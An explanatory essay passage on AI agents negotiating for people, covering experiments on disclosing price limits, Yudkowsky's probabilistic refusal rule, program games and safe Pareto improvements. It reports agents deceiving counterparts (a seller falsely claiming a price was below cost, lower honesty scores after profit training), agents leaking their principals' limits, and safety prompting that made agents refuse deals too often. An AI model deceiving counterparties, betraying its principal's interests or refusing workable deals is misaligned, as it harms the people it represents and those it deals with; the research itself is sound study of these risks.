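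These instructions included the agent's limit, such as the lowest price a seller would take, which is the kind of information Kennedy kept from Moscow. An agent needs its limit to judge an offer, but it may reveal the limit in a message, or the other side may work it out. In some experiments, agents that knew the other side's limit hardly used it, while in others they used it to take nearly the whole surplus.

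### Stronger models and tougher instructions

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. The version that led to real exchanges used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In two others, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals just as fair.

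Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the effect was not statistically significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the employees chose their own instructions, so the evidence about instructions is weaker than the evidence about models.

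A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), tested instructions more directly. Agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, and Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the results more than the instructions did.

The bicycle sale also shows how casually an agent can reveal what it could pay. In the version with only Opus agents, the buyer's agent advertised that it had up to $100 for the right bicycle. The seller's agent asked for about $75 and said it was "open to talking it through". The buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. The seller could have tried for $100, but this was one sale between colleagues, and Anthropic didn't vary what the agents knew about each other, so the sale can't show whether revealing the budget affected the price.

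### When only one side knows the other's limit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, did vary it. Their agents bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, the buyer and seller each sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

Each agent knew its own limit and either the other side's exact limit or just the range that limit came from. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always possible. There were four conditions: both agents, only the buyer, only the seller, or neither knew the other's exact limit. Each of five models negotiated against itself 80 times in each condition.

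Standard theory predicts that an agent who alone knows the other's limit will get most of the surplus, but the opposite happened. In the table, negotiations without a deal count as zero.

| Model | Buyer's share when neither knows | Buyer's share when only the seller knows | Seller's share when neither knows | Seller's share when only the buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 70% | 47% | 68% |
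| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 69% | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 58% | 60% | 64% |

Telling the seller the buyer's limit raised the buyer's share of the surplus by 15 to 18 percentage points, and telling the buyer the seller's limit raised the seller's share by 5 to 21 points. When each knew the other's limit, they split the surplus almost evenly.

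Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this mainly to the opening offers. Suppose the buyer of the rice would pay up to $2.55 and the seller would take $1.65. A buyer who knows the seller's limit has no reason to bid below $1.65. Based on the average for negotiations in which both sides knew each other's limits, this buyer would open at about $1.76. Buyers who knew only the range typically opened about a fifth of the way up it, which here would be $1.38.

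Buyers who didn't know the seller's limit opened beyond it in 66 percent of negotiations, and sellers who didn't know the buyer's limit opened beyond it in 71 percent. When both sides knew the limits, 5 to 7 percent of openings went beyond them. Not knowing the limit helped the uninformed agents in the way Schelling said a commitment helps a negotiator. They later conceded more than the informed agents, but they still did better because they had started so far out.

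The informed agents also bargained more softly than when both sides were informed, opening slightly less aggressively and then conceding more. By the end, sellers' offers were worse for themselves by 13 percent of the surplus, and buyers' by 21 percent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that an agent that knows a good deal exists settles for it instead of pressing for more. That can't be the whole explanation, because the uninformed agents could also tell from the price ranges that a deal was possible.

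The rules also meant that extreme opening bids carried little risk. A hopeless bid used up only one of six rounds, and at least 97.5 percent of negotiations ended in a deal under every condition. If some pairs had had no possible deal, an agent facing an extreme bid might have left. Each model also bargained only with itself, and a tougher opponent might have made better use of the same information.

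The informed agents tried to mislead. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, with 1 meaning misleading but technically true, and their averages were between 1.0 and 1.3. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. But the misleading messages did not bring the informed agents a larger share.

### Training agents on profit

Companies that sell negotiating agents will probably train them to get better prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that brings more reward. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They trained the model once as a buyer and once as a seller, each time against an untrained opponent whose limit only the trained agent knew.

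They then tested it in all four conditions. The table shows how far one of their two training methods moved the average price of completed deals in the trained agent's favour, as a percentage of the surplus.

| Who knew the other side's limit | Trained buyer | Trained seller |
|---|---|---|
| Only the trained agent | 45.4 | 34.5 |
| Both agents | 30.6 | 37.0 |
| Only the untrained agent | 19.4 | 33.4 |
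| Neither | 20.5 | 47.7 |

The trained buyer improved most when only it was given the other side's limit, possibly because it had trained under that condition. But among the conditions it hadn't trained under, it improved more when both agents were given each other's limits than when it wasn't given the seller's. This suggests that it learned to use the information. The trained seller bargained about as hard whether or not it had the buyer's limit, so it seems to have learned to bargain hard in general.

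The trained buyer and sellers all became less honest, although nothing in the reward favoured lying. In the condition they had trained in, the buyer's honesty rating fell by about 0.35 points, and the seller's fell by 0.44 or 0.72, depending on the training method. The trained sellers also completed fewer deals, and their success rate fell by 13 or 28 percentage points. One trained seller's average price was slightly above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average when it agreed.

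When the same trained model played both sides, deals favoured the seller, and the two sides together lost up to 14 percent of the surplus compared with untrained agents. The untrained Qwen3-8B also didn't show the advantage for uninformed agents found in the five other models. Principals therefore can't count on the other side's agent failing to use information about their limits.

### Opposite effects in different models

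*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) found that some models exploit the other side's limit very effectively when they know it. The study tested ten models, again mostly against copies of themselves. In one game, a buyer and seller took turns sending messages about the price of a single item. Under "coarse" disclosure, the agents learned only that some price would benefit both. Under "full" disclosure, they learned each other's exact limits.

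Erdogan and colleagues scored each negotiation from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split. If the seller gets a share s of the surplus, the score is 4s(1 − s), so a 90–10 split scores 0.36. With six messages, full disclosure raised the average score for seven models and lowered it for three. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Grok 4.7 agents reached a deal every time under full disclosure, up from 80 percent, but the deals were much more lopsided.

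The agent who made the first offer usually benefited. The table gives the seller's average share of the surplus in completed deals.

| Model, messages and disclosure | Seller makes the first offer | Buyer makes the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, two messages, coarse | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.1, two messages, full | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1, six messages, full | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages, full | 98.7% | 17.4% |

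With only two messages, the negotiation is an ultimatum game. GPT-5.1 agents that knew both limits accepted far smaller shares than people usually do, so the agent making the offer could take almost everything. With six messages, the other agent could counter with its own price, and GPT-5.1's deals became more equal, but Grok 4.7's remained very unequal.

Erdogan and colleagues also gave exact limits to just one side. In two-message negotiations where the seller went first, informing only the seller raised its average gain in all ten models, compared with coarse disclosure. When the buyer went first, the seller could only accept or refuse, so it had little use for the buyer's limit, and its gain was unchanged or lower in nine of the ten. The comparison is imperfect because the uninformed buyer also no longer knew for certain that a deal was possible.

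These results and those of Miceli-Barone and colleagues can both be right. An agent that can make a final offer can set it just inside the other side's limit. In a game with several rounds of simultaneous offers, neither side can do this until the end, and extreme opening offers have time to work. The two groups also tested different models, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

In the third game, an auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price at the same time, so no agent could open with an extreme price and concede later. The auction paired the highest-bidding buyer with the lowest-asking seller, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In a test with four models, telling only the buyers everyone's exact limits still lowered the sellers' share of the gains, and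 telling only the sellers raised it.

Under full disclosure, when everyone knew the exact limits, both sides often asked for too much. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6 percent of the possible gains under coarse disclosure, which in this game revealed only how the buyers and sellers ranked, but 64.1 percent under full disclosure. Grok 4.7's result fell from 97.4 to 62.1 percent, and only one of the ten models improved. The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers, but buyers bid less than sellers asked. Schelling's two letter writers missed a trade in the same way.

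Exact information can also help both sides when they negotiate over more than price. In a game where two agents traded several kinds of goods, they did better if each gave up what the other valued more. With two kinds of goods, knowing how the other side ranked them was often enough. Learning the other side's exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7 to 90.8 percent of the maximum but raised GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9 to 79.0 percent. With ten kinds, knowing the exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

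GPT-6 Sol's agents therefore did worse with more information when swapping two goods, but better in six-message negotiations over a price. A principal couldn't tell from one kind of negotiation whether it would be safe to reveal private information to the same model in another kind.

A mediator may let negotiators benefit from sharing information without revealing it to their opponents. In a smaller test with four models, Erdogan and colleagues gave both agents' exact values to a third copy of the model and told it to maximise their total gains. It proposed a swap that each agent could privately accept or refuse. The results were close to the best possible, whereas agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better with only rankings than with exact values. A real mediator would have to be neutral and keep both sides' values secret.

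### Agents that reveal their own limits

AI agents often volunteer their limits to the other side. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested agents acting for people in 18 kinds of negotiation, including refunds, medical bills and private sales. Each agent's instructions gave the worst terms it could accept. The other side was a computer program that followed a fixed script.

Under the script, the other side normally moves part of the way towards its own limit each time the agent rejects an offer or asks for more. But if the agent reveals its principal's limit, the other side offers exactly that amount and never improves on it.

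Liu first tried a simple rule-based agent that shared useful evidence, asked for a supervisor when told an offer was final, and never mentioned its limit. On a scale where 0 is the principal's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could reach, the agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the average fell to 0.00.

That collapse results directly from how Liu programmed the other side. It shows how much a principal could lose to an opponent that exploits a limit perfectly, but not how much they would lose to a typical one. Liu calls the program deliberately harsher than current language models and cites Miceli-Barone and colleagues' finding that models often fail to use a known limit.

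The frequency of disclosure is more informative because it depends on the tested models' own behavior. Liu ran 17 models through 1,435 scenarios each. The table shows how often each model told the other side its principal's limit and how often it agreed to terms worse than that limit.

| Model | Stated the limit | Agreed to worse terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 80% | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 74% | 3% |
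| Qwen3.5-2B | 52% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 52% | 2% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 48% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33% | 5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 17% | 2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 12% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2% | 26% |

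Most of the models were much better at respecting the limit than at keeping it secret. In one episode, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent, running on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, asked for $165 but added that the customer would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The agent thereby revealed the lowest amount that would avoid a complaint. The provider offered $145, and the agent accepted.

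Pressure from the other side doesn't explain most of the disclosures. One of Liu's scripts was designed to extract private information, sometimes by asking about the limit directly, but it raised the average rate of disclosing the limit by only about one percentage point.

Liu measured how revealing the limit affects language models by adding a sentence that disclosed it to the first message from each of two models. In negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the added sentence, and where the model hadn't already revealed its limit, the result fell by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for the other. Both models lost less than the rule-based agent, largely because they had won less to begin with. Their deal rates also fell, by 18 and 11 percentage points.

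All 17 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and had at most about 120 billion parameters. Liu ran them with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Liu didn't test the strongest commercial models, which may reveal less.

### Working out a limit from the offers

An agent that never mentions its limit can still reveal it through its offers. Suppose a buying agent has a limit of $150 and opens at $100. After each refusal, it raises its bid by 40 percent of the gap between that bid and the limit, so its next two bids are $120 and $132.

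Suppose an AI buyer bids $100, then $120, then $132. Its second raise, $12, is 60 percent of its first, $20. If each later raise is also 60 percent of the one before, the raises will add up to 20 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $50. A seller who works this out after three bids can predict that the bidding will stop at $150.

People sometimes make smaller and smaller concessions to pretend they are near their limit, as Casey the landlord did, so a seller who sees the pattern once shouldn't trust it too much. But a popular AI agent may bid the same way in thousands of sales, and sellers who share their records could learn how its bids relate to its limit.

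Liu points to Barkha Rani's *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026), which treats this leak formally and proposes randomised policies as a defence. Suppose the buying agent picks a random share of the gap to close for each bid, between 30 and 50 percent. Even a seller who knew this rule could conclude from the same three bids only that the limit was between $144 and $160. More bids would narrow the range, so randomness slows the leak but doesn't stop it.

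An agent could also base its bids on something else, such as recent prices for similar goods, and use its limit only to decide when to stop. The seller would then learn little about the limit until the agent reached it. Liu didn't count leaks through offers, so the table probably understates how often the other side could have learned a limit.

A negotiator that tries to infer the other side's limit can also be misled. In one of the negotiations run by Erdogan and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40 falsely said that $25 was below its cost. The GPT-5.1 buyer, whose own limit was $26.60, concluded in its private notes that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above $25 and raised its bid to $26. The seller repeated its false claim and refused, although the deal would have benefited both.

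### Teaching agents to protect their principals

Attempts to make agents more discreet have so far mostly made them less willing to deal. Liu reports that Bojie Li and Noah Shi tried prompting and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) in a test called PrincipalBench. The methods shifted models between leaking information and refusing too much.

Liu found a similar trade-off when applying PrincipalBench's prompts to Qwen3.5-9B. The agent breached its duties less often, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 percent to 26 percent. The share of cases in which it reached the right outcome without a serious breach fell by seven percentage points. The trade-off would suit a principal who could easily deal with someone else, but not a patient who has a hospital bill to settle.

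A checklist of duties made no clear difference. Software designed to block unauthorised agreements stopped nearly all of them, but it didn't read the agent's messages, so it didn't prevent the agent from disclosing its limit. A filter could remove sentences that state the limit, but the other side could still learn it from the agent's bids.

### Knowing the limit and knowing the rule

The other side can know an agent's limit without knowing whether or when the agent will go that far. Schelling's resolute house buyer had a known limit but no fallback.

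Suppose a seller would take $1.65 for the rice and knows that the buying agent's limit is $2.55. The seller can accept $2.10 now and gain $0.45, or hold out for $2.50 to gain $0.85 and risk getting nothing. Holding out is better only if the chance that the agent will pay $2.50 is more than about 53 percent, and the seller can't work out that chance from the limit alone.

Showing the seller the agent's rule could hurt or help the buyer, even if the agent's limit is $2.55 in both cases. If the seller learned that the agent always pays up to its limit in the last round, the seller would hold out, costing the buyer $0.40. If the seller learned that the agent never pays more than $2.10, the seller would accept that price at once.

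*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a theoretical model of a seller's pricing agent and a buyer's purchasing agent. Proof that the pricing agent estimated a high value for the buyer can justify a high price, while proof that it follows a restrained pricing rule can reassure the buyer that it won't take more than the seller authorised. Verification helps the two sides trade only if it covers the point they disagree about.

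The experiments with language models are mostly about known limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, Liu, and Erdogan and colleagues gave the other side facts such as an agent's limit or how it valued different goods, but not the agent's instructions for when to concede. A direct test would compare negotiations in which one agent sees the other's full instructions with negotiations in which it sees only the limit.

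A negotiator may be able to predict what an AI agent will do without seeing its instructions. If the negotiator knows which public model the agent runs on and can guess roughly what its principal told it, they can rehearse the talks many times against a copy. Anthropic re-ran its book markets dozens of times to compare models and instructions, and a seller could do the same to find out how long a buying agent usually holds out.

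## Refusing unfair offers with a calculated probability

Rehearsing against a copy of an AI agent helps a negotiator only if the agent gives more to tougher opponents. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a way to compromise that doesn't reward toughness. The agent accepts unfair offers often enough to save most deals, but refuses them often enough that the other side would do better, on average, by making a fair offer.

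In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagined two agents that can read each other's source code and play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each scores 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose one agent insists on terms that give it 14 and the other 9. The other would score one point more by agreeing than if both always defected, but then every agent that could read its code would insist on the same terms.

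Refusing anything below 12 would also hurt the agent, because the opponent may honestly believe that 13 for itself and 11 for the agent is fair. Yudkowsky proposes accepting less than a fair share only if the opponent also gets less than its fair share. For example, the agent could accept 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent. Both would get more than 8, but the opponent would have done better by agreeing to 12 each.

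A take-it-or-leave-it offer has no such middle outcome, but the agent can create one on average by accepting only some of the time. A reader of the post suggested accepting the 13–11 terms with 80 percent probability, so that the opponent would average 12, the same as from fair terms. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum game* (2016) sets the probability slightly below this break-even point, so that the opponent does a little worse by making an unfair demand than a fair one.

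### Calculating the probability

Suppose a proposer and a responder are dividing 100 and get nothing without a deal. The responder thinks 50 each is fair, but the proposer demands 60. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects 60p, which is less than the 50 from an even split if p is below 5/6, or about 83 percent. At p = 0.82, the proposer expects 49.2 and the responder 32.8.

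A responder who always accepted would get 40, but proposers who knew this would have no reason to offer 50. Rejecting every offer below 50 would leave both players with nothing even if the proposer had asked for 51.

More generally, the responder must accept a demand of d with a probability below 50/d. Yudkowsky wants the proposer's expected gain to fall only slowly as the demand rises, so that an honest disagreement wastes as little as possible. In the table, the expected gain falls by 0.08 for each point demanded above 50, which gives the 82 percent used above.

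| Proposer's demand | Chance that the responder accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 55 | 90% | 49.6 | 40.6 |
| 60 | 82% | 49.2 | 32.8 |
| 70 | 69% | 48.4 | 20.7 |
| 80 | 60% | 47.6 | 11.9 |
| 90 | 52% | 46.8 | 5.2 |

The responder can show this table to the proposer, who will see that 50 is the best demand. The claimant with a visible fallback of 40 had no such protection, because the counterpart could hold out without risk until the claimant accepted 40. Here the proposer also knows that the responder will usually accept 40, but the risk of refusal outweighs the extra 10 the proposer would gain.

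The right probability depends on what the proposer would get without a deal. If the proposer could get 20 elsewhere, the responder would have to keep the probability of accepting a demand for 60 below 75 percent.

Giving the proposer a second chance weakens the rule in the same way. Suppose the proposer can demand 60 and, if the responder refuses, fall back on an equal split. The proposer then expects 0.82 × 60 + 0.18 × 50, or 58.2, which is more than the 50 from proposing an equal split at the start. To prevent this, the responder must either end the talks after a refusal or accept less often at both stages. For example, the responder could accept the 60 half the time and the later equal split less than 80 percent of the time. The rule is therefore awkward for ordinary haggling, in which people often have good reasons to come back with a better offer.

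### The cost of an honest disagreement

Suppose A thinks 50 each is fair, while B sincerely thinks B deserves 60. If B proposes to keep 60, A accepts with 82 percent probability, so they lose 18 of the 100 on average. If A proposes an equal split, B thinks A is asking for 10 too much and must accept less than 80 percent of the time. If B accepts 78 percent of the time, each expects 39. Either way, they lose about a fifth of the surplus, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

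A could do slightly better by offering B the full 60 and keeping 40 for certain. But if A always did this, B would gain by claiming to deserve 60 whether or not B believed it. Yudkowsky therefore applies the rule to proposers too. A proposer dividing $10 with someone who rejects anything below $9 should offer $9 no more than 55 percent of the time, so that person averages at most $4.95.

Stuart Armstrong responded to the 2013 post with a less wasteful idea, in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. A would get 40 and B 50, and they would throw away only 10. But B would get 50 whatever B claimed, so a spiteful B could say that A deserved only 10 and lose nothing. The small penalties in Yudkowsky's rule discourage this.

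Some waste seems unavoidable. According to Yudkowsky, Armstrong had earlier proved that any bargaining solution that always avoids waste gives agents a reason to lie about their preferences.

### How people respond to low offers

People also refuse low offers more often than high ones, though presumably without calculating probabilities. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4 percent of the money and responders refused 16.2 percent of offers.

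A proposer who kept 59.6 out of 100 and had an 83.8 percent chance of acceptance would expect to earn 49.9, almost exactly the break-even point. This may be a coincidence, because the averages combine many different offers.

Acceptance rates for each offer give a better test. Yudkowsky quotes rates from an experiment with $10, and approximate rates for people who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The table shows what proposers could expect to earn, calculated from these rates.

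| Offer to responder | All responders accept | Proposer expects | High scorers accept | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

Refusals made offers of $3 or less clearly unprofitable. But offering $4 instead of $5 cost proposers only 6 cents on average, and against high scorers it gained them 57 cents. These responders accepted slightly unfair offers too often to discourage such offers.

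People refuse very low offers more often than the rule requires, and Yudkowsky suggests that this could make sense if some responders are pushovers. Suppose most responders accept $3 with 70 percent probability, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90. If more than one responder in 14 instead accepts it with 90 percent probability, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering $3 than $5. The others must then refuse more often to protect themselves. If proposers could read each responder's policy, they could exploit only the pushovers, and the others could return to the original rule.

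Some AI agents may concede too much. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie*, found that language models' choices in the ultimatum game depended on the stakes and on whether the opponent was a human or AI. BFI's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (2026), the University of Chicago's summary of the study, describes a self-interested mode in which models accept minimal amounts. In another mode, models offered considerably more than half, which Araujo and Uhlig link to the risk of refusal. A responder who published an acceptance rule could show such a proposer that an equal split would not be refused.

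People also take into account what the proposer could have offered. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which responders were far more likely to accept $2 when the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. Refusing in that case would not have discouraged unfair offers. This suggests people refuse partly to influence proposers, not only because they dislike unequal outcomes.

### Who decides what is fair

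Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes that each agent has some definition of a fair outcome. Two parties have no common unit for measuring how much each values a deal, so dividing the benefits equally has no obvious meaning.

People disagree even about how to divide money. Oosterbeek and colleagues mention studies with average offers of 26 percent in Peru and 51 percent in Japan. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares Kenyan farmers with American students. The farmers were less likely to accept low offers, and almost half refused an offer of 30 percent.

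In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni thinks even advanced AIs might fail to agree on a fair division, and favours safe Pareto improvements partly because they don't require such agreement.

A proposer gains nothing by adopting a self-serving idea of fairness against a responder who follows the rule. In the example, a proposer who demands 70 gets 48.4 on average instead of 50. Responders can also be too greedy. One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a blog post about the rule, asked why a responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share on offer. A proposer who cared only about money would then offer two thirds. The responder would accept 44 percent of the time and get about 30 out of 100 on average, less than the 50 from accepting an equal split.

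A more effective way to cheat is to change what the other side considers fair. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a used car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer, so a price of $6,500 splits the surplus equally. If the owner convinces the buyer that the car is worth $6,000 to the owner, the price that seems to split the surplus equally rises to $7,000. A buyer following the rule would accept that price every time. To avoid being misled, the buyer needs evidence of what the car is worth to the owner, or a standard of fairness that doesn't depend on it, such as the price of similar cars.

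### Keeping to a refusal

Even after a dice roll comes up "refuse," the responder would do better to take the 40 than to get nothing. Even a small chance of giving in can stop the rule from deterring unfair demands. With an acceptance probability of 82 percent, a demand of 60 becomes profitable if the proposer thinks the responder will reverse more than about 7 percent of refusals. Lowering the acceptance probability to 70 percent would raise that threshold to about 44 percent, but it would also reduce the responder's expected payoff from 32.8 to 28.

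Yudkowsky's reply draws on logical decision theory, under which an agent should consider how its choice affects people who try to predict it. By this reasoning, a responder should refuse unfair offers because a habit of accepting them would bring worse ones. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes refusing $4 out of $10 with 17 percent probability as a way to build a reputation for acting rationally. But this reasoning gives a responder little reason to refuse if nobody can predict the decision or will hear about it. Yudkowsky also acknowledged in 2016 that nobody had formally derived the rule from the theory.

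A principal could remove the temptation by giving the rule to a delegate whose instructions nobody can change. Some evidence suggests that deciding in advance makes people firmer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher in studies where responders had to set a minimum before seeing the offer. They think this procedure makes people pay more attention to fairness, so commitment may not be the cause.

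The proposer could also lock in a demand for 80 before reading the responder's rule. Yudkowsky would have the responder refuse just as often, since otherwise every proposer would gain by locking in a high demand. Refusing discourages only proposers who expect it. A proposer who has already locked in a demand can't lower it, so both sides lose whenever the responder refuses.

The other side also has to believe that the responder really leaves the decision to chance. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its writer, who ran a risk analysis team at a financial technology company, used a version of the rule in a pay review. They told their boss that they would certainly stay if they got the top rating, had a 90 percent chance of staying with an average rating, and had a 50 percent chance if the company put them on a performance improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a six on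 a ten-sided die and stayed.

The boss didn't see the roll. The writer had offered to use a random number generator and share a hash of its starting number, but the boss thought this was unnecessary. The hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, would have let the boss check later that the writer hadn't changed the number. But the writer could still have chosen a starting number that gave the result they wanted. It is safer for the boss to add a second number after receiving the hash, so that neither person controls the result.

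Past deals can also show whether an agent follows its stated rule. An agent that accepts demands of 60 with 82 percent probability would accept 20 such demands in a row less than 2 percent of the time.

### Demands backed by threats

A threat can change what looks fair by making the disagreement outcome worse. Suppose the proposer can spend 10 to make the responder lose 40 if they don't reach a deal. Dividing the gains over that outcome equally gives the proposer 65 and the responder 35, so each is 75 better off than if the proposer carried out the threat. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions*, Diffractor warns that dividing gains this way would encourage people to invent worse ways of hurting each other.

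Diffractor suggests starting instead from what each side would do for its own benefit if the talks really failed. The proposer wouldn't spend 10 just to hurt the responder, so the fair division would stay at 50 each. Diffractor calls this an open question, because a dispute may have several such starting points and the method is hard to extend to more than two parties.

Following the rule also leads to larger losses against pure extortion. Suppose someone demands 30 and will otherwise spend 10 to make the victim lose 40. If the victim pays with probability p, the extortionist gains 30p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is negative only when p is below 25 percent. A victim who pays 24 percent of the time loses 37.6 on average, compared with 30 by always paying. Refusing this often makes sense only if it prevents enough threats to justify the extra loss.

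When attacks are cheap, the victim must refuse almost every time. In Hack and Wu's ransomware example, one ransom covered the cost of 1,440 attacks, so the business would be unprofitable only if victims paid in fewer than one in 1,440 attacks.

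## Fallback offers between agents that can read each other's policies

A responder who refuses unfair offers with a calculated probability has to let some good deals fail. Two AI agents that can read each other's policies may be able to avoid some of this loss. Each keeps its original demand but adds a fallback offer that takes effect only if the demands clash and the other agent's policy meets a stated condition. With the right condition, the other agent gains nothing by demanding more.

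Researchers have tried to prove that agents would choose these fallbacks for their own benefit. The proof depends on assumptions about what the agents believe and can check. In 2026, one of the researchers acknowledged a flaw in a published version of the proof.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's code before making its move, so its policy can respond to the other side's policy.

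*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 for the prisoner's dilemma. The program cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise.

With Keiffer and Deutsch's payoffs, two players who both submitted this program would gain 10 cents each. If one switched to a program that wasn't a copy, the other's program would defect, and the player who switched would lose 10 or 20 cents. So neither player has a reason to switch, although each would do better by defecting in a single round of the ordinary game.

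The program is fragile because one extra space in the code would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. It is also hard to adapt to bargaining. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma are content to copy a program that leads to mutual cooperation, but a buyer and seller would first have to agree on the price to write into it.

### The fear of being seen to back down

In the 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works to prevent catastrophic conflicts between powerful AIs, DiGiovanni describes how binding programs could make such conflicts more likely. Suppose two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Like Schelling's two letter writers, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

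Each AI could try to avoid conflict by lowering its demand if it finds that the two sides' demands are incompatible. DiGiovanni thinks an AI might reject this safeguard because the other side could see that it was going to back down, and demand more. The AI may therefore prefer to commit unconditionally to its original demand. If both AIs reason this way, neither backs down and they end up in conflict.

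Suppose A and B are dividing 100 and get nothing without a deal. A demands 50, but its program accepts whatever B leaves if their demands clash. If B reads this program before choosing a demand, it can demand 80 or even 90 and get it. If A's program instead never accepts less than 50, B's best reply is to demand the other 50. But if B has already committed to demanding 80, both get nothing.

A commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* on LessWrong thought that smart agents could solve this problem with a policy like Yudkowsky's probabilistic refusal. DiGiovanni replied that the opponent may have committed earlier, when it expected to face a different policy.

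### Making a clash less harmful

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts because it trusts their judgment more than its own.

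Each country can either send its army to demand the desert, or yield the desert and use its army only for defence. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. To avoid this, the parliaments tell their commissions not to raise armies. Each country can still send its leader to demand the desert. If both do, there is no war and each country gets 1. But the parliaments also tell the commissions to treat this harmless clash as if it were worth −5 to each country.

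The commissions now face the same payoff table as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −5. Otherwise, each gets what it would have got anyway. The parliaments don't have to estimate the chance of war or agree on who should get the desert.

If only Aliceland gave up its army, Bobbesia could invade, which would bring Bobbesia 5 and Aliceland −5. Each commission therefore follows the new instruction only if the other commission has an equivalent one. Otherwise, it sends its army to demand the desert.

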